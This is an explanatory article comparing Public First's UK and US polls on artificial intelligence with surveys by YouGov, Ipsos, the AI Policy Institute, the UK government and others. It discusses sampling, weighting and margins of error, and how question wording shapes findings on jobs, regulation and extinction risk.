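# Public First's AI polls compared with YouGov, the AI Policy Institute, Ipsos and other surveys

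## Public First's AI polls and the surveys compared with them

Public First is a British research consultancy that has polled adults in the United Kingdom and the United States about artificial intelligence since March 2023. Its reports cover how people feel about AI, what they use it for, what worries them and which rules they want. Other organisations, including YouGov, Ipsos, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), Rethink Priorities and the UK government, have asked similar questions over the same period. Some of the results are similar and others differ widely. Explaining why requires knowing who each pollster interviewed, how it found them and what it asked.

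Public First polls on many subjects, including AI. In *Written evidence (FON0060)*, its founding partner, James Frayne (2024), cited a February 2024 poll of 2,010 adults to a House of Lords inquiry into the future of news. The firm has its headquarters in London and an office in Washington, and its regular work includes a partnership with the news outlet Politico to run polls in both countries. It belongs to the British Polling Council, whose members agree to publish the question wording and full tables behind the results they release.

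Seb Wride has led the polling team since 2019. His profile page, Public First's *Seb Wride*, lists him as Director of Polling, with a background in psychology, an MPhil and published research on musical taste and personality. The staff list, Public First's *Team*, has him as Partner, Public Opinion, in charge of data and polling, while a newer Public First page has "Partner, Research & Insights". He is a co-author of the firm's main AI reports, but Jonathan Dupont, the partner for economics, is listed first on each. Because the reports do not identify each author's contribution, their findings should be attributed to the firm, and only what Wride said or wrote alone should be attributed to him.

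### The polls of March 2023

The first UK poll surveyed 2,003 adults online from 8 to 14 March 2023 (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023, *What does the public think about AI?*). The US poll surveyed 2,052 people from 8 to 19 March (Dupont, Wride and colleagues, 2023, in a separate American report with the same title). Nearly everyone in these samples answered before that year's publicity about AI risk. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, the open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the largest models came out on 22 March, and the one-sentence statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war followed at the end of May.

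Public First then weighted the answers, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matched the population. It used raking, also called iterative proportional fitting. Suppose women aged 25 to 34 make up 8% of the country but only 6% of the sample. Each of them then counts as 8/6, or about 1.33 people. Correcting age and gender upsets the balance of regions, so the next step adjusts the weights to correct the regions, and the one after that does the same for social grade, the British classification of households by occupation. The steps repeat, and after a few rounds the weights settle and the sample fits the population on all of these traits at once.

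Both questionnaires were long, covering familiarity with AI, feelings about it, what people thought it could already do, jobs, schools, medical diagnosis, copyright, surveillance, the arrival of human-level AI, whether an AI could be conscious or have rights, and catastrophic risk. Several questions were paired with a control question about something other than AI. For example, respondents were asked whether children should learn to work without AI, and also whether they should learn to work without calculators and internet searches. In the UK, 20% would let AI companies train on any public text or images, while 57% would let a human learn from any of it. When the firm asked people to justify the difference, 78% chose the answer that humans and computers are different, and Dupont and his co-authors concluded that most had no clearly considered view. They also warned that "select all that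 apply" questions tend to understate agreement, because people do not tick everything they agree with.

The American report seems to include parts of the British text by mistake. Its summary has 63% in favour of banning AI tools in exams and 41% for homework, which are the UK figures, but later the report has 55% and 36%. The summary gives the expected arrival of human-level AI as between 2023 and 2029, while the main text gives the 2030s. The note on weighting lists social grade, which American pollsters do not normally use. The safer source for American results is the tables that Murphy (2023) posted on 30 March 2023 in *New Polling on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, where the US sample is 2,053, one person more than in the report.

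### The polls of 2024 and 2026

For the next round, Public First ran four polls across the two countries. The UK results appeared in two editions, both titled *What does the public think about AI?* The first (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) came out in June with a foreword from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. The second (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) followed in July on Public First's own site. Neither edition gives sample sizes or fieldwork dates, but both place the fieldwork before the Prime Minister called the general election on 22 May 2024. Some figures differ slightly between them. The share of UK adults optimistic about technology is 56% in the June edition and 53% in the July one, and the share who regularly use chatbots is 15% in the body of one edition and 13% in the other.

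The questionnaire's topics had changed with the news. It no longer had separate sections on schools, copyright, surveillance and the rights of machines. The new sections covered AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for the user), AI companions, chatbots at work, deepfakes and election misinformation, and superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than any human). In a forced-choice question, people also had to pick between a statement about staying at the technological frontier and one about developing AI responsibly even if China takes the lead.

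A less visible change in the answer options affects comparisons between the years. In 2023 respondents judged whether a policy was a good or a bad idea. In 2024 they could also answer that it was unnecessary now but might be needed later, and the headline figures count only those who wanted it now. Under this stricter measure, a policy's reported support could fall without anyone having changed their mind.

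The April 2026 POLITICO Poll, which Public First carried out in the United States, asked about AI alongside cryptocurrency, lobbying and the midterm elections, according to Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). Respondents chose between hypothetical candidates with different backers and said which campaign groups they had heard of (9% had heard of Leading the Future, the largest pro-AI group). People may answer a question on AI rules differently after thinking about money in politics than after thinking about medical diagnosis. Public First also polls for companies, including Google, for which it interviewed 5,583 and 2,019 UK adults in March and April 2026. Walkden's *New Polling for Google UK* (2026) describes the same weighting as in 2023.

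### Panels, random samples and margins of error

Most of these polls draw on an opt-in online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. The 2023 reports describe an "online survey" without naming a supplier, but British polls of this type usually use an opt-in panel. The alternative is a probability sample, in which the pollster draws names or addresses at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so that each person has a known chance of selection.

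Verian (2026) used the second approach for a UK poll on AI. It drew respondents at random from its Public Voice panel, gave more weight to people who had a lower chance of selection, and then used a statistical model to correct for nonresponse. It made one compromise, collecting responses over a short period by web only instead of over two to three weeks by web and telephone, and judged that this harmed the make-up of the sample only modestly.

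Random selection is what gives the margin of error its meaning. If *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* the number of people interviewed, then 95% of random samples will land within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

of the true figure. For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 2,000 the square root is 0.0112, and the margin is 2.2 percentage points either way. At 20% it shrinks to about 1.8. Halving it takes four times as many interviews. A difference between two polls has a wider margin than either poll alone, about 3.1 points for two samples of 2,000. If Public First's 2024 sample was about that size, the fall from 49% to 47% in the share of UK adults who expect human-level AI by the end of the 2030s could be chance. The rise from 19% to 43% in those who had used ChatGPT several times could not.

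Weighting increases the margin of error because counting some respondents more than others makes estimates less precise. The design effect is the factor by which the variance grows. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a US survey on a probability-based panel, had 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68, so it was about as precise as a simple random sample of 790. This raises its margin of error at 50% from 2.7 points to 3.5.

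The margin-of-error formula has no sound basis for an opt-in panel. The consultancy Narrative Strategies (2026) acknowledges that a traditional margin "does not strictly apply" to its own poll of registered voters, which used a non-probability sample. The bigger danger with such samples is bias. Weighting by age, region and class cannot correct it if people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others in the same groups. That may matter little for most subjects, but it directly affects the answers in a poll about AI, and interviewing more people from the same panel does not fix it.

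The meaning of a percentage also depends on its base, the group it is a percentage of. In the June 2024 edition, 72% of UK workers who use chatbots find them helpful. Only 35% of workers had used one at work, so this is about 25% of all workers. The 2023 reports give the results of their extinction question on two bases, everyone asked and those who expressed an opinion.

### The comparison surveys

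YouGov runs its own opt-in panels in Britain and the United States. In Britain it typically interviews around 2,000 adults and leaves out Northern Ireland, which Public First's UK samples include. In the United States it selects respondents as well as weighting them. For a UMass Lowell poll (2026), for example, YouGov interviewed 1,092 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched a model of the adult population on gender, age, race and education. It had built the model from census data, voting records in a government survey and an exit poll. It then weighted those 1,000 by an estimate of how likely each was to end up in the sample. YouGov's surveys don't all cover the same population. *AI Usage* (2026), for example, covered 1,082 adult citizens rather than all adults.

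AIPI, an American think tank founded in 2023, campaigns for stricter rules on AI and often polls on specific proposals. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from web panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It weighted them by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and whether they had passed attention checks, which catch people who click without reading. Likely voters tend to be older and more educated than the general public, so AIPI and Public First percentages describe somewhat different groups even when the question is the same.

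Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in the effective altruism movement, surveyed about 2,400 US adults online in April 2023 and adjusted the results to represent the country's adult population. The survey was partly meant to repeat and extend questions YouGov had just asked. This makes it unusually useful for comparison, because most pollsters write their own questions, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gap between polls comes from the wording.

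Ipsos, a research company based in France, surveys attitudes to AI in some thirty countries, mostly through online panels. In several poorer countries, those panels lean towards people who live in cities and have more education. In the United States, Ipsos also has KnowledgePanel, which it recruits by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. It lends internet access to households without it. Ipsos used this panel for a post-election survey of 1,705 adults in November (Ipsos, 2026). Although that survey was about politics, it gives an idea of the precision such a panel allows.

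The UK government's survey, "Public attitudes to data and AI", began in 2021 under the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which later became part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Each wave has interviewed more than 4,000 adults online and a group in the low hundreds by telephone. The telephone interviews are for digitally excluded adults, who seldom or never go online and whom a web survey will almost always miss. The fourth wave took place in the summer of 2024, and its results appeared that December.

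King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) also reports a survey on jobs, in which the polling company Opinium questioned the general public, young people, university students and employers in the second half of April 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | Source of sample | Number | Margin by the simple formula | Margin after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | UK adults | Online, supplier not named | 2,003 | 2.2 | Not given |
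| UMass Lowell, by YouGov | US adults | Opt-in panel, matched | 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.05 |
| AIPI | US likely voters | Web panels | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| Narrative Strategies | US registered voters | Non-probability | 1,033 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Ipsos | US adults | Probability panel | 1,705 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | US adults | Probability panel | 1,330 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

The YouGov, AIPI and Narrative Strategies samples are almost the same size, but their stated margins of error range from 3.0 to 4.2 points. The larger margins account for the precision lost to weighting, so they don't indicate a worse poll. If weighting reduced Public First's precision as much as AIPI's, its margin would be about 3 points rather than 2.2.

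### Two readings of the evidence

Pollsters with different owners, panels and weighting schemes keep finding that people worry about AI and want governments to regulate it. Their agreement could be evidence that the findings are right, since so many separate errors would be unlikely to point the same way. But the polls may share the same errors. Most of the samples come from people who volunteer for online surveys, and many of those people have given AI little thought. They may be offering pseudo-opinions, answers made up on the spot, in which case the results would agree because pollsters asked similar panels similar questions.

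Phrasing affects how people answer even questions about their own knowledge. In 2023, 55% of UK adults told Public First that they could explain what AI was; in 2024, 31% were confident that they could explain how modern AI models worked. Both answers can be true, and a headline about public understanding could use either. Pollsters can also test whether people have settled opinions on AI risk and regulation by rewording a question without changing its substance. The figures should stay roughly the same if opinions are settled, but move by much more than the two or three points that sampling error can explain if people are improvising.

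## Where the surveys agree on concern and regulation

### Jobs

Most people in Britain expect AI to put people out of work. In March 2023, Dupont and colleagues found that 64% of UK adults expected it to increase unemployment, while 20% expected no overall effect. In the 2024 poll, they found that 66% thought an increase likely. The difference could be due to chance, and the question seems to have changed slightly, from what effect people expected to how likely a rise was.

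In April 2026, King's College London tested a stronger claim. Given two statements, 57% of respondents chose the one saying that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates and cause widespread unemployment, 17% chose the one saying that it will create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, and 26% didn't know. Neither statement covered a modest net loss of jobs, so the lower figure of 57% doesn't mean that people had become less worried. On a separate question, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses.

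These polls all used online samples, but a random sample gives much the same answer. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote to randomly chosen addresses across the UK, inviting adults to respond online or on paper. DSIT (2026) had 30,698 usable responses, and 63% of adults selected job losses as a risk of AI. Only about 21% of the adults at those addresses took part, so non-response could bias the results, but the sample was not drawn from an opt-in panel.

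King's College London also repeated a question Ipsos had asked 1,085 US adults in January 2026, about whether AI will create new jobs to make up for the ones lost. In the UK 28% agreed and 48% disagreed, compared with 35% and 53% in the US. Both American figures are higher because only 12% of Americans said they didn't know, half the British share.

Many people want governments to prevent AI from taking jobs. In Public First's polls, 57% of UK adults in 2023 and 56% in 2024 said that governments should try to do this. In 2023, 29% said they should not. In DSIT's survey, 71% agreed that legislation was needed to prevent AI from replacing jobs. Some of the gap between 57% and 71% probably comes from acquiescence, people's tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. In a March 2026 Ipsos survey, almost 75% of Americans favoured government action to prevent job losses, according to the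 campaign group Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026).

Fewer people fear for their own jobs than worry about job losses in general. In the King's College London survey, 38% of workers worried that AI would replace them, while 69% worried about job losses in general. In the government tracker's 2024 wave, 40% of adults expected AI to harm job opportunities for themselves and their families, according to DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). In spring 2026, 41% of employed Americans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The questions and samples differ, but the three results are within three points of each other.

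### Mood

When Public First showed people a list of emotions in 2023, 46% said AI made them curious and 42% interested, while 17% were scared. Curiosity still came first in 2024, but people were about a fifth more likely to choose negative emotions than the year before. (That is a relative rise, as from 30% to 36%, rather than one of 20 percentage points.)

The public seems gloomier about AI in the government tracker, where online respondents typed one word for how they felt about it. Of 3,225 valid answers in summer 2024, 444 were "scary" and 289 were "worried". The next most common were "unsure" and "concerned". Among the twelve most common words, only "good" was clearly positive, and 116 people typed it.

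The question format could explain most of this difference. People who feel both curious and frightened can tick both on a list, but if they can type only one word, they may well give the stronger feeling. Public First's own data support this explanation. When its 2023 respondents described their feelings in their own words, they often sounded more concerned than the list results had suggested. One wrote, "It's exciting, but also scary."

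Both series also moved in the same direction. Between the tracker's 2022 and 2024 waves, "scary" rose from 292 mentions to 444 and "worried" from 171 to 289, although the number of valid answers may have changed too. Over the same period, the share of people who could explain AI at least partly rose from 57% to 71%, so the country as a whole didn't become less anxious as familiarity grew. Among people aged 55 and over, the ten most common words were all negative, while people under 35 were more likely to type words such as "good" and "smart".

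By 2026, wariness of AI and use of it were both widespread. King's College London found that 41% of the UK public were afraid of AI and 48% would rather avoid it, yet 43% said they would use it in the future. In DSIT's address survey, 59% had used generative AI in the previous three months, and only 3% had no concerns about AI. The most common worry was inaccurate information (74%), followed by privacy and security (69%) and job losses.

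### Support for a regulator and for specific rules

Three polls in early 2023 asked about an AI agency modelled on a medicines regulator. Public First asked UK adults whether a new agency similar to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) was a good or a bad idea, and 62% supported it. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked Americans whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices, and estimated that 70% would say yes and 21% no. Monmouth University asked 805 Americans nearly the same question in January and found 55% in favour and 41% opposed.

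All three found a majority, but the two American polls are 15 points apart with almost identical wording. Chance would explain a gap of about four points between random samples of these sizes. Rethink Priorities recruited respondents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, while Monmouth usually polls by telephone. GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause also appeared between the two polls. The results don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the gap. A poll that YouGov ran for AIPI in August 2023 found 56% support for a federal AI agency, close to Monmouth's figure. A cautious reading is that a little over half of Americans, and perhaps more, supported one that year.

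Respondents do not seem to have simply agreed to every policy Public First listed. In 2023 only 20% thought banning new research into AI was a good idea, and 42% wanted more government funding for such research. In 2024 the ban was the only policy on the list that more people called a bad idea (40%) than wanted now (17%). The MHRA-style agency had majority support in every group that Public First checked in 2023, including groups by age, class, Brexit vote, voting intention and general optimism about technology.

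The most popular policies in the 2024 poll were about openness and responsibility. The figures count only people who wanted a policy introduced immediately, so they are a fairly strict measure of support.

| Policy, UK adults, 2024 | Want it now |
|---|---|
| Clearly mark AI-generated content | 76% |
| Make AI companies legally liable for negative outcomes | 70% |
| Make companies disclose details of their models, such as training data and safety testing | 68% |
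| Create an intergovernmental body to monitor AI safety | 68% |
| Ban exports of advanced AI to hostile governments | 65% |
| Keep track of data centres and advanced chips | 63% |
| Ban AI-generated content in political campaigns | 57% |

In the same poll, 56% agreed that the country should move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. Some people must therefore have backed several new rules and also agreed that Parliament should be careful about making them.

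Other British surveys reached similar majorities with quite different questions. As part of the British Social Attitudes series, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, gave people a list of measures and asked which would make them more comfortable with AI. Laws and regulations that prohibit some uses and guide the rest drew 72%, up from 62% in the previous survey. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person can find a law reassuring without wanting Parliament to pass it. DSIT asked more directly in its address survey. There 80% agreed that legislation was needed to make AI systems safer, 59% of them strongly, and 78% agreed that it was needed to make their development more transparent. (The 59% is a share of all adults.)

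Agree-or-disagree questions like DSIT's encourage people to agree. King's College London avoided this by making respondents choose between two options, each with a stated drawback. 66% said that AI companies should be closely regulated to minimise unintended harm even if that slows innovation, while 13% said that companies should be free to develop AI as fast as possible even at the risk of unintended harm.

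People can want AI regulated without trusting the government to do it. YouGov (2023) found that 68% of Britons had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The tracker's question was broader, covering whether people trusted various organisations to act in their best interest. In 2024, 38% trusted the government, up from 31% a year earlier. The 2024 interviews took place within weeks of the July election and the change of government.

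Regulators did far better in the tracker, with 67% trusting them. This may explain why an agency at arm's length from ministers is so popular with a public that doubts the government. Public First also asked in 2023 who should decide what AI tools are allowed to do. Respondents mostly chose national governments, regulators and the legal system, while 21% chose the developers and 16% the users.

### American opinion in 2026

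American surveys from 2026 all find that more people want additional or firmer rules than want fewer, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the answer options. Public First conducts the POLITICO Poll, so the results in POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* don't independently confirm the firm's other work. Two more sets of results come from organisations that campaign for AI rules. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) covers eight states with competitive Senate races and ten closely fought House districts, and *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) was conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

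Two news organisations, The Center Square (2026) and Fox News, also published polls. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports the Fox News poll. The most recent poll is Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO | 2024 Trump voters | Should the federal government stay out, set broad principles or impose strict rules? | 13% stay out, about 75% principles or strict rules |
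| AI Policy Institute | Likely voters, Senate battlegrounds | Regulatory guardrails or no regulation? | 81% guardrails, 6% none |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Adult citizens | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 8% too much, 26% about right |
| ARI | Republican voters | Should the government be able to delay an AI system that experts find dangerous? | 81% yes, 8% no |
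| Balara | Registered voters | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very urgent |
| The Center Square | Registered voters | Is there too little, too much or about the right amount of regulation? | 45% too little, 13% too much, 23% about right |
| Quinnipiac University | Adults | Require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |

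The figures above 80% come from questions to which few people would say no. ARI asked respondents to suppose that national security experts had already found a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between guardrails and no regulation at all, which left no option for those content with a few light rules. The POLITICO Poll offered a milder option, but its 75% combines support for that option with support for strict regulation. Quinnipiac's 86% is more impressive because the question mentioned a drawback.

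Annenberg's question is the most even-handed of these, with an answer on each side and one in the middle, and Annenberg still found a clear majority, 65%. The Center Square asked almost the same thing in June and got a figure 20 points lower. Much of that gap comes from people without an opinion. Annenberg recorded 1% as not sure, while 19% of The Center Square's respondents chose none of the three answers. Without these two groups, The Center Square's figure rises to 56% and Annenberg's to 66%, which halves the gap. The rest could come from the dates, from surveying registered voters instead of all adult citizens, or from asking how much regulation exists instead of what the government has done. Annenberg got its 65% in the spring and repeated its core questions in June and July.

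Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans want more AI regulation, but the Democratic majority is larger. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans said there was too little regulation. Another 39% of Republicans said the amount was about right, and 7% said there was too much. The 24-point gap between the parties is large, but AI divides them less than other subjects. Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, and the parties were closest on AI regulation, though still 65 points apart.

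In Britain the political gap is much narrower. Sippy and colleagues found that laws would reassure 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right. Income and digital skills predicted the answers better than political outlook did.

### Whether AI is good or bad overall

There is much less agreement on whether AI will do more good than harm. In 2024 Public First found that Britons were moderately more likely to feel positive than negative about what AI would bring, although many were unsure or expected no effect on themselves. A few months later the government tracker found a similar balance, with 43% of adults expecting AI to be good for society and 33% expecting it to be bad. When asked about the effect on themselves, 39% expected it to be good and 29% bad.

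Survey results a year later were quite different. When Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults for the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation that favours faster adoption of AI, 39% saw AI as more of a risk to the economy and 20% as more of an opportunity (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025, *What the UK Thinks About AI*). In the King's College London survey of April 2026, 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed.

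Part of the contrast comes from what people were asked to judge. In the Ipsos survey, views of AI's effect on people personally were closely balanced. Among those aged 45 to 54, for example, 29% saw mainly a risk to themselves and 27% mainly an opportunity. On national security, 59% of all adults saw a risk. The same people in the same week were evenly divided on one subject and strongly negative on another, and a question about the economy should draw more negative answers than one about AI in general.

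The samples probably matter as well. In summer 2024, 60% of the tracker's main sample, which came from an opt-in online panel, had used an AI chatbot in the previous three months. About eighteen months later, when use had presumably grown, 56% of DSIT's random address sample had used AI that produces human-like text or speech over a similar period. Unless many of the tracker's respondents were counting ordinary customer-service bots, its panel had too many AI users. In the Ipsos survey, which used a probability panel, 56% of workers who had never used generative AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it weekly at work. A sample with too many users would therefore make the country look more hopeful than it is.

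Leaving out people who are barely online makes less difference. In the tracker's telephone sample, 51% expected AI to be bad for them personally and 17% expected it to be good. But only about 5% of UK adults had not used the internet in the three months before DSIT's address survey, so including them in the right proportion would lower the tracker's 39% by about one point.

The way pollsters group answers can also change the result. In the tracker's 2023 wave, 14% expected a positive effect on society, 25% expected a negative one and 58% were neutral, according to UKAuthority's *Survey shows most people neutral on impacts of AI*. A year later the neutral share was about 20%. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far. The tracker uses a scale from 0 to 10, and the 2023 figures probably counted several middle scores as neutral, while the 2024 figures counted only the exact midpoint. DSIT's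 address survey used a scale from 1 to 10, which has no middle number. The most common score was 5 (20% of adults), so anyone who chose it to mean "neutral" was just on the negative side of the scale.

Measuring the effect of the date requires one pollster to repeat the same question. Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) did this in the United States, asking whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In June 2023, 35% said good and 34% said bad. The figures were 48% and 28% in July 2025, and 39% each in March 2026. The 20-point lead for "good" disappeared in eight months, which is far more than chance would produce. A similar shift in Britain would help explain the King's College London figures, but none of the British surveys has a comparable series for those years.

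The American polls of early 2023 disagreed even more. Monmouth found that 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% more harm than good and 46% equal amounts. Three months later Rethink Priorities estimated 48%, 31% and 19% for the same answers. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities also offered more finely graded answers, so people who leaned slightly one way could say so.

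The gradations can't explain the whole difference. The neutral share fell by 27 points, and even if all of those people had moved to the hopeful side, the hopeful share would have reached only 36%. An unusually technology-friendly sample might explain the rest. But if Rethink Priorities' sample differed from Monmouth's only in being keener on AI, it should have shown less support for an FDA-style regulator, because the people in it who expected more good than harm were more likely to oppose one. Rethink Priorities found more support than Monmouth did.

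A middle option makes a similar difference in the 2026 surveys. Annenberg found that 17% expected AI to be good for the United States over ten years, 42% expected it to be bad and 32% expected both equally. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and found that 34% expected AI to do more good than harm, 53% expected more harm than good and 13% had no opinion. Splitting Annenberg's middle group evenly between the two sides gives 33% good and 58% bad, not far from Quinnipiac's result.

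People can be hopeful about AI and still want more regulation. Among the Americans in Annenberg's survey who expected AI's effect to be very positive, 43% said the government had done too little to regulate it. That figure is rough because the group had only 84 people. Among the 420 who expected good and bad effects in equal measure, 57% said the same.

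## How wording changes answers on extinction, slowing down and China

Most polls find majority support for regulating AI, whatever the exact question. The figures on extinction, slowing AI down and competition with China vary much more, from small minorities to large majorities.

### Extinction in British polls

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) surveyed 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024. Without mentioning AI, it asked them to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Elsey and Moss estimated that 9% of Britons would name AI or robots. Climate change came first (58%), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). A year earlier, YouGov had shown people a list of possible causes and let them choose up to three, and 17% chose robots or AI.

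Seeing AI on a list probably explains part of the gap. Nearly everyone in the 2024 survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two on average, which would tend to lower YouGov's percentages. Climate change (38%), pandemics (29%) and asteroids (20%, against 25% for cosmic events in the open question) all got lower shares on YouGov's list. Nuclear war got a higher share (55%), possibly because about a third of people in the open question mentioned war without naming nuclear or similar weapons. If AI's share had fallen like the shares for climate change, pandemics and asteroids, it would have been 6% or 7% instead of 17%. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

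YouGov's timing could also have raised its figure, because it ran the poll shortly after the 2023 public statement on extinction risk. In earlier polls using the same list, 5% chose AI in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. Wording can't explain the ten-point rise that followed, since the question stayed the same.

Neither survey measures how many people expect AI to end humanity. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still name its most likely causes. Only about a tenth of YouGov's respondents thought human extinction was likely in their lifetime.

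In September 2023, Ipsos asked a probability panel directly how likely AI was to lead to human extinction. In *Public attitudes to AI* (2023), 19% of 5,098 people aged 16 and over thought it likely, 54% thought it unlikely, 18% chose neither and 9% didn't know. Public First used a much lower threshold in 2024. Dupont and colleagues found that 24% of UK adults saw a greater than 10% chance of a superintelligence causing extinction in the next 100 years.

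Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 15% counts toward Public First's 24%, but would probably have told Ipsos that it was unlikely. Public First's figure should therefore be higher than Ipsos's, and a five-point gap is, if anything, surprisingly small. Ipsos, unlike Public First, set no time limit, which may have narrowed the gap.

Public First's respondents were also more likely to expect a superintelligence to be hostile than to expect it to wipe out humanity. 38% thought it likely that one would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. If the same people answered both this question and the one on extinction, at least 14% of adults expected it to try but put the chance of extinction at 10% or less. They may have thought it would fail, or that nobody would build one in time.

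### One question with two percentages

Public First published two figures for the share of Britons who in 2023 saw at least a 10% chance of advanced AI causing extinction within a hundred years. The figure is 21% in the summary by Dupont and colleagues and 27% "of those who expressed an opinion" in their main text. If both come from the same question, they differ only because the second excludes people who gave no opinion.

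The two figures imply that 21/27 of the sample, or 78%, had an opinion. The other 22% or so, roughly 445 of the 2,003 people interviewed, gave no estimate. Because both percentages are rounded, the true share without an estimate could be anywhere from 19% to 25%. Readers can check it against the full tables that Murphy posted.

In the same summary, "around half" of people put the chance below 1 in 100. In the main text, that half is also a share of those with an opinion, which would be about 39% of everyone. The summary therefore seems to put percentages with two different bases side by side.

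The choice of base changes the direction of the trend, because the 2024 figure of 24% is higher than 21% but lower than 27%. The 21% is the better comparison because it describes all UK adults, but a three-point rise is weak evidence of growing fear. It is barely more than chance would produce between two samples of 2,000, and the wording changed from "advanced AI" to "superintelligence".

Ipsos' figure similarly rises from 19% to 26% if the base includes only people who called extinction either likely or unlikely.

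### Extinction in American polls

In an April 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov had recently asked about extinction without a time limit, and 44% called it likely (17% very likely and 27% somewhat likely).

Extending the period from 10 to 50 years added 13 points, so the time limit matters. The other 22 points are harder to attribute to it, because Ipsos set no limit in Britain and found only 19%. The answer options probably contributed. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely", which suits someone who thinks the risk is small but real, and did not count that answer in its 22%. People with the same view may have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's poll, which counted toward its 44%.

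Some people who leaned towards "likely" could likewise have chosen Ipsos' middle option. But even if all 18% who chose it leaned that way, the British figure would be 37%. Americans may have been more inclined than Britons to expect the worst, but showing this would require asking the same question in both countries.

Answers differ again when polls ask for a number. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier Rethink Priorities survey in which half of Americans put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15% or more, although the most common answer was about 1%. In Public First's British poll, only 27% of people with an opinion put the chance at 10% or more, over a slightly longer period.

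The answer format may explain some of this. Public First reported its results in bands, including one for chances below 1 in 100. If respondents saw those bands, they could tell that a tiny probability was a sensible answer, whereas 15 can feel like a low number on a scale from 0 to 100.

Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* covers a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo in October 2025. Of those adults, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If the headline is right that more than half also thought AI likely to destroy humanity, at least one person in ten called both likely. Some of those people could have been thinking of a war fought with AI weapons, which wouldn't require superhuman AI. Others may have called any scenario they read likely.

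### Concern about extinction

People can worry about something they think is unlikely. When YouGov asked Americans in 2023 how concerned they were that AI might end the human race, 18% said they were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might answer this question according to how probable they thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt.

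YouGov found that people who used AI were more concerned about it ending humanity. Of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so the users don't seem to have been more anxious in general. In Britain, however, people who had never used generative AI were more likely to see it as a risk to society. People who rarely use AI may find it threatening in everyday life without thinking it is powerful enough to end humanity.

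By the end of September 2026, Quinnipiac University found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned, 27 points above YouGov's 46% in 2023. Quinnipiac used softer wording. It asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and a threat to survival is less severe than the end of the human race.

A question YouGov has repeated gives a rough idea of how much opinion had moved. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. That is an average rise of 9 points across the two groups. If moderates moved by about that much, the other 18 points of the gap come from wording, the make-up of the samples, or the dates within September.

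The dates matter because extinction was unusually prominent in the news that month. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Coxon's post had drawn more than 110 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

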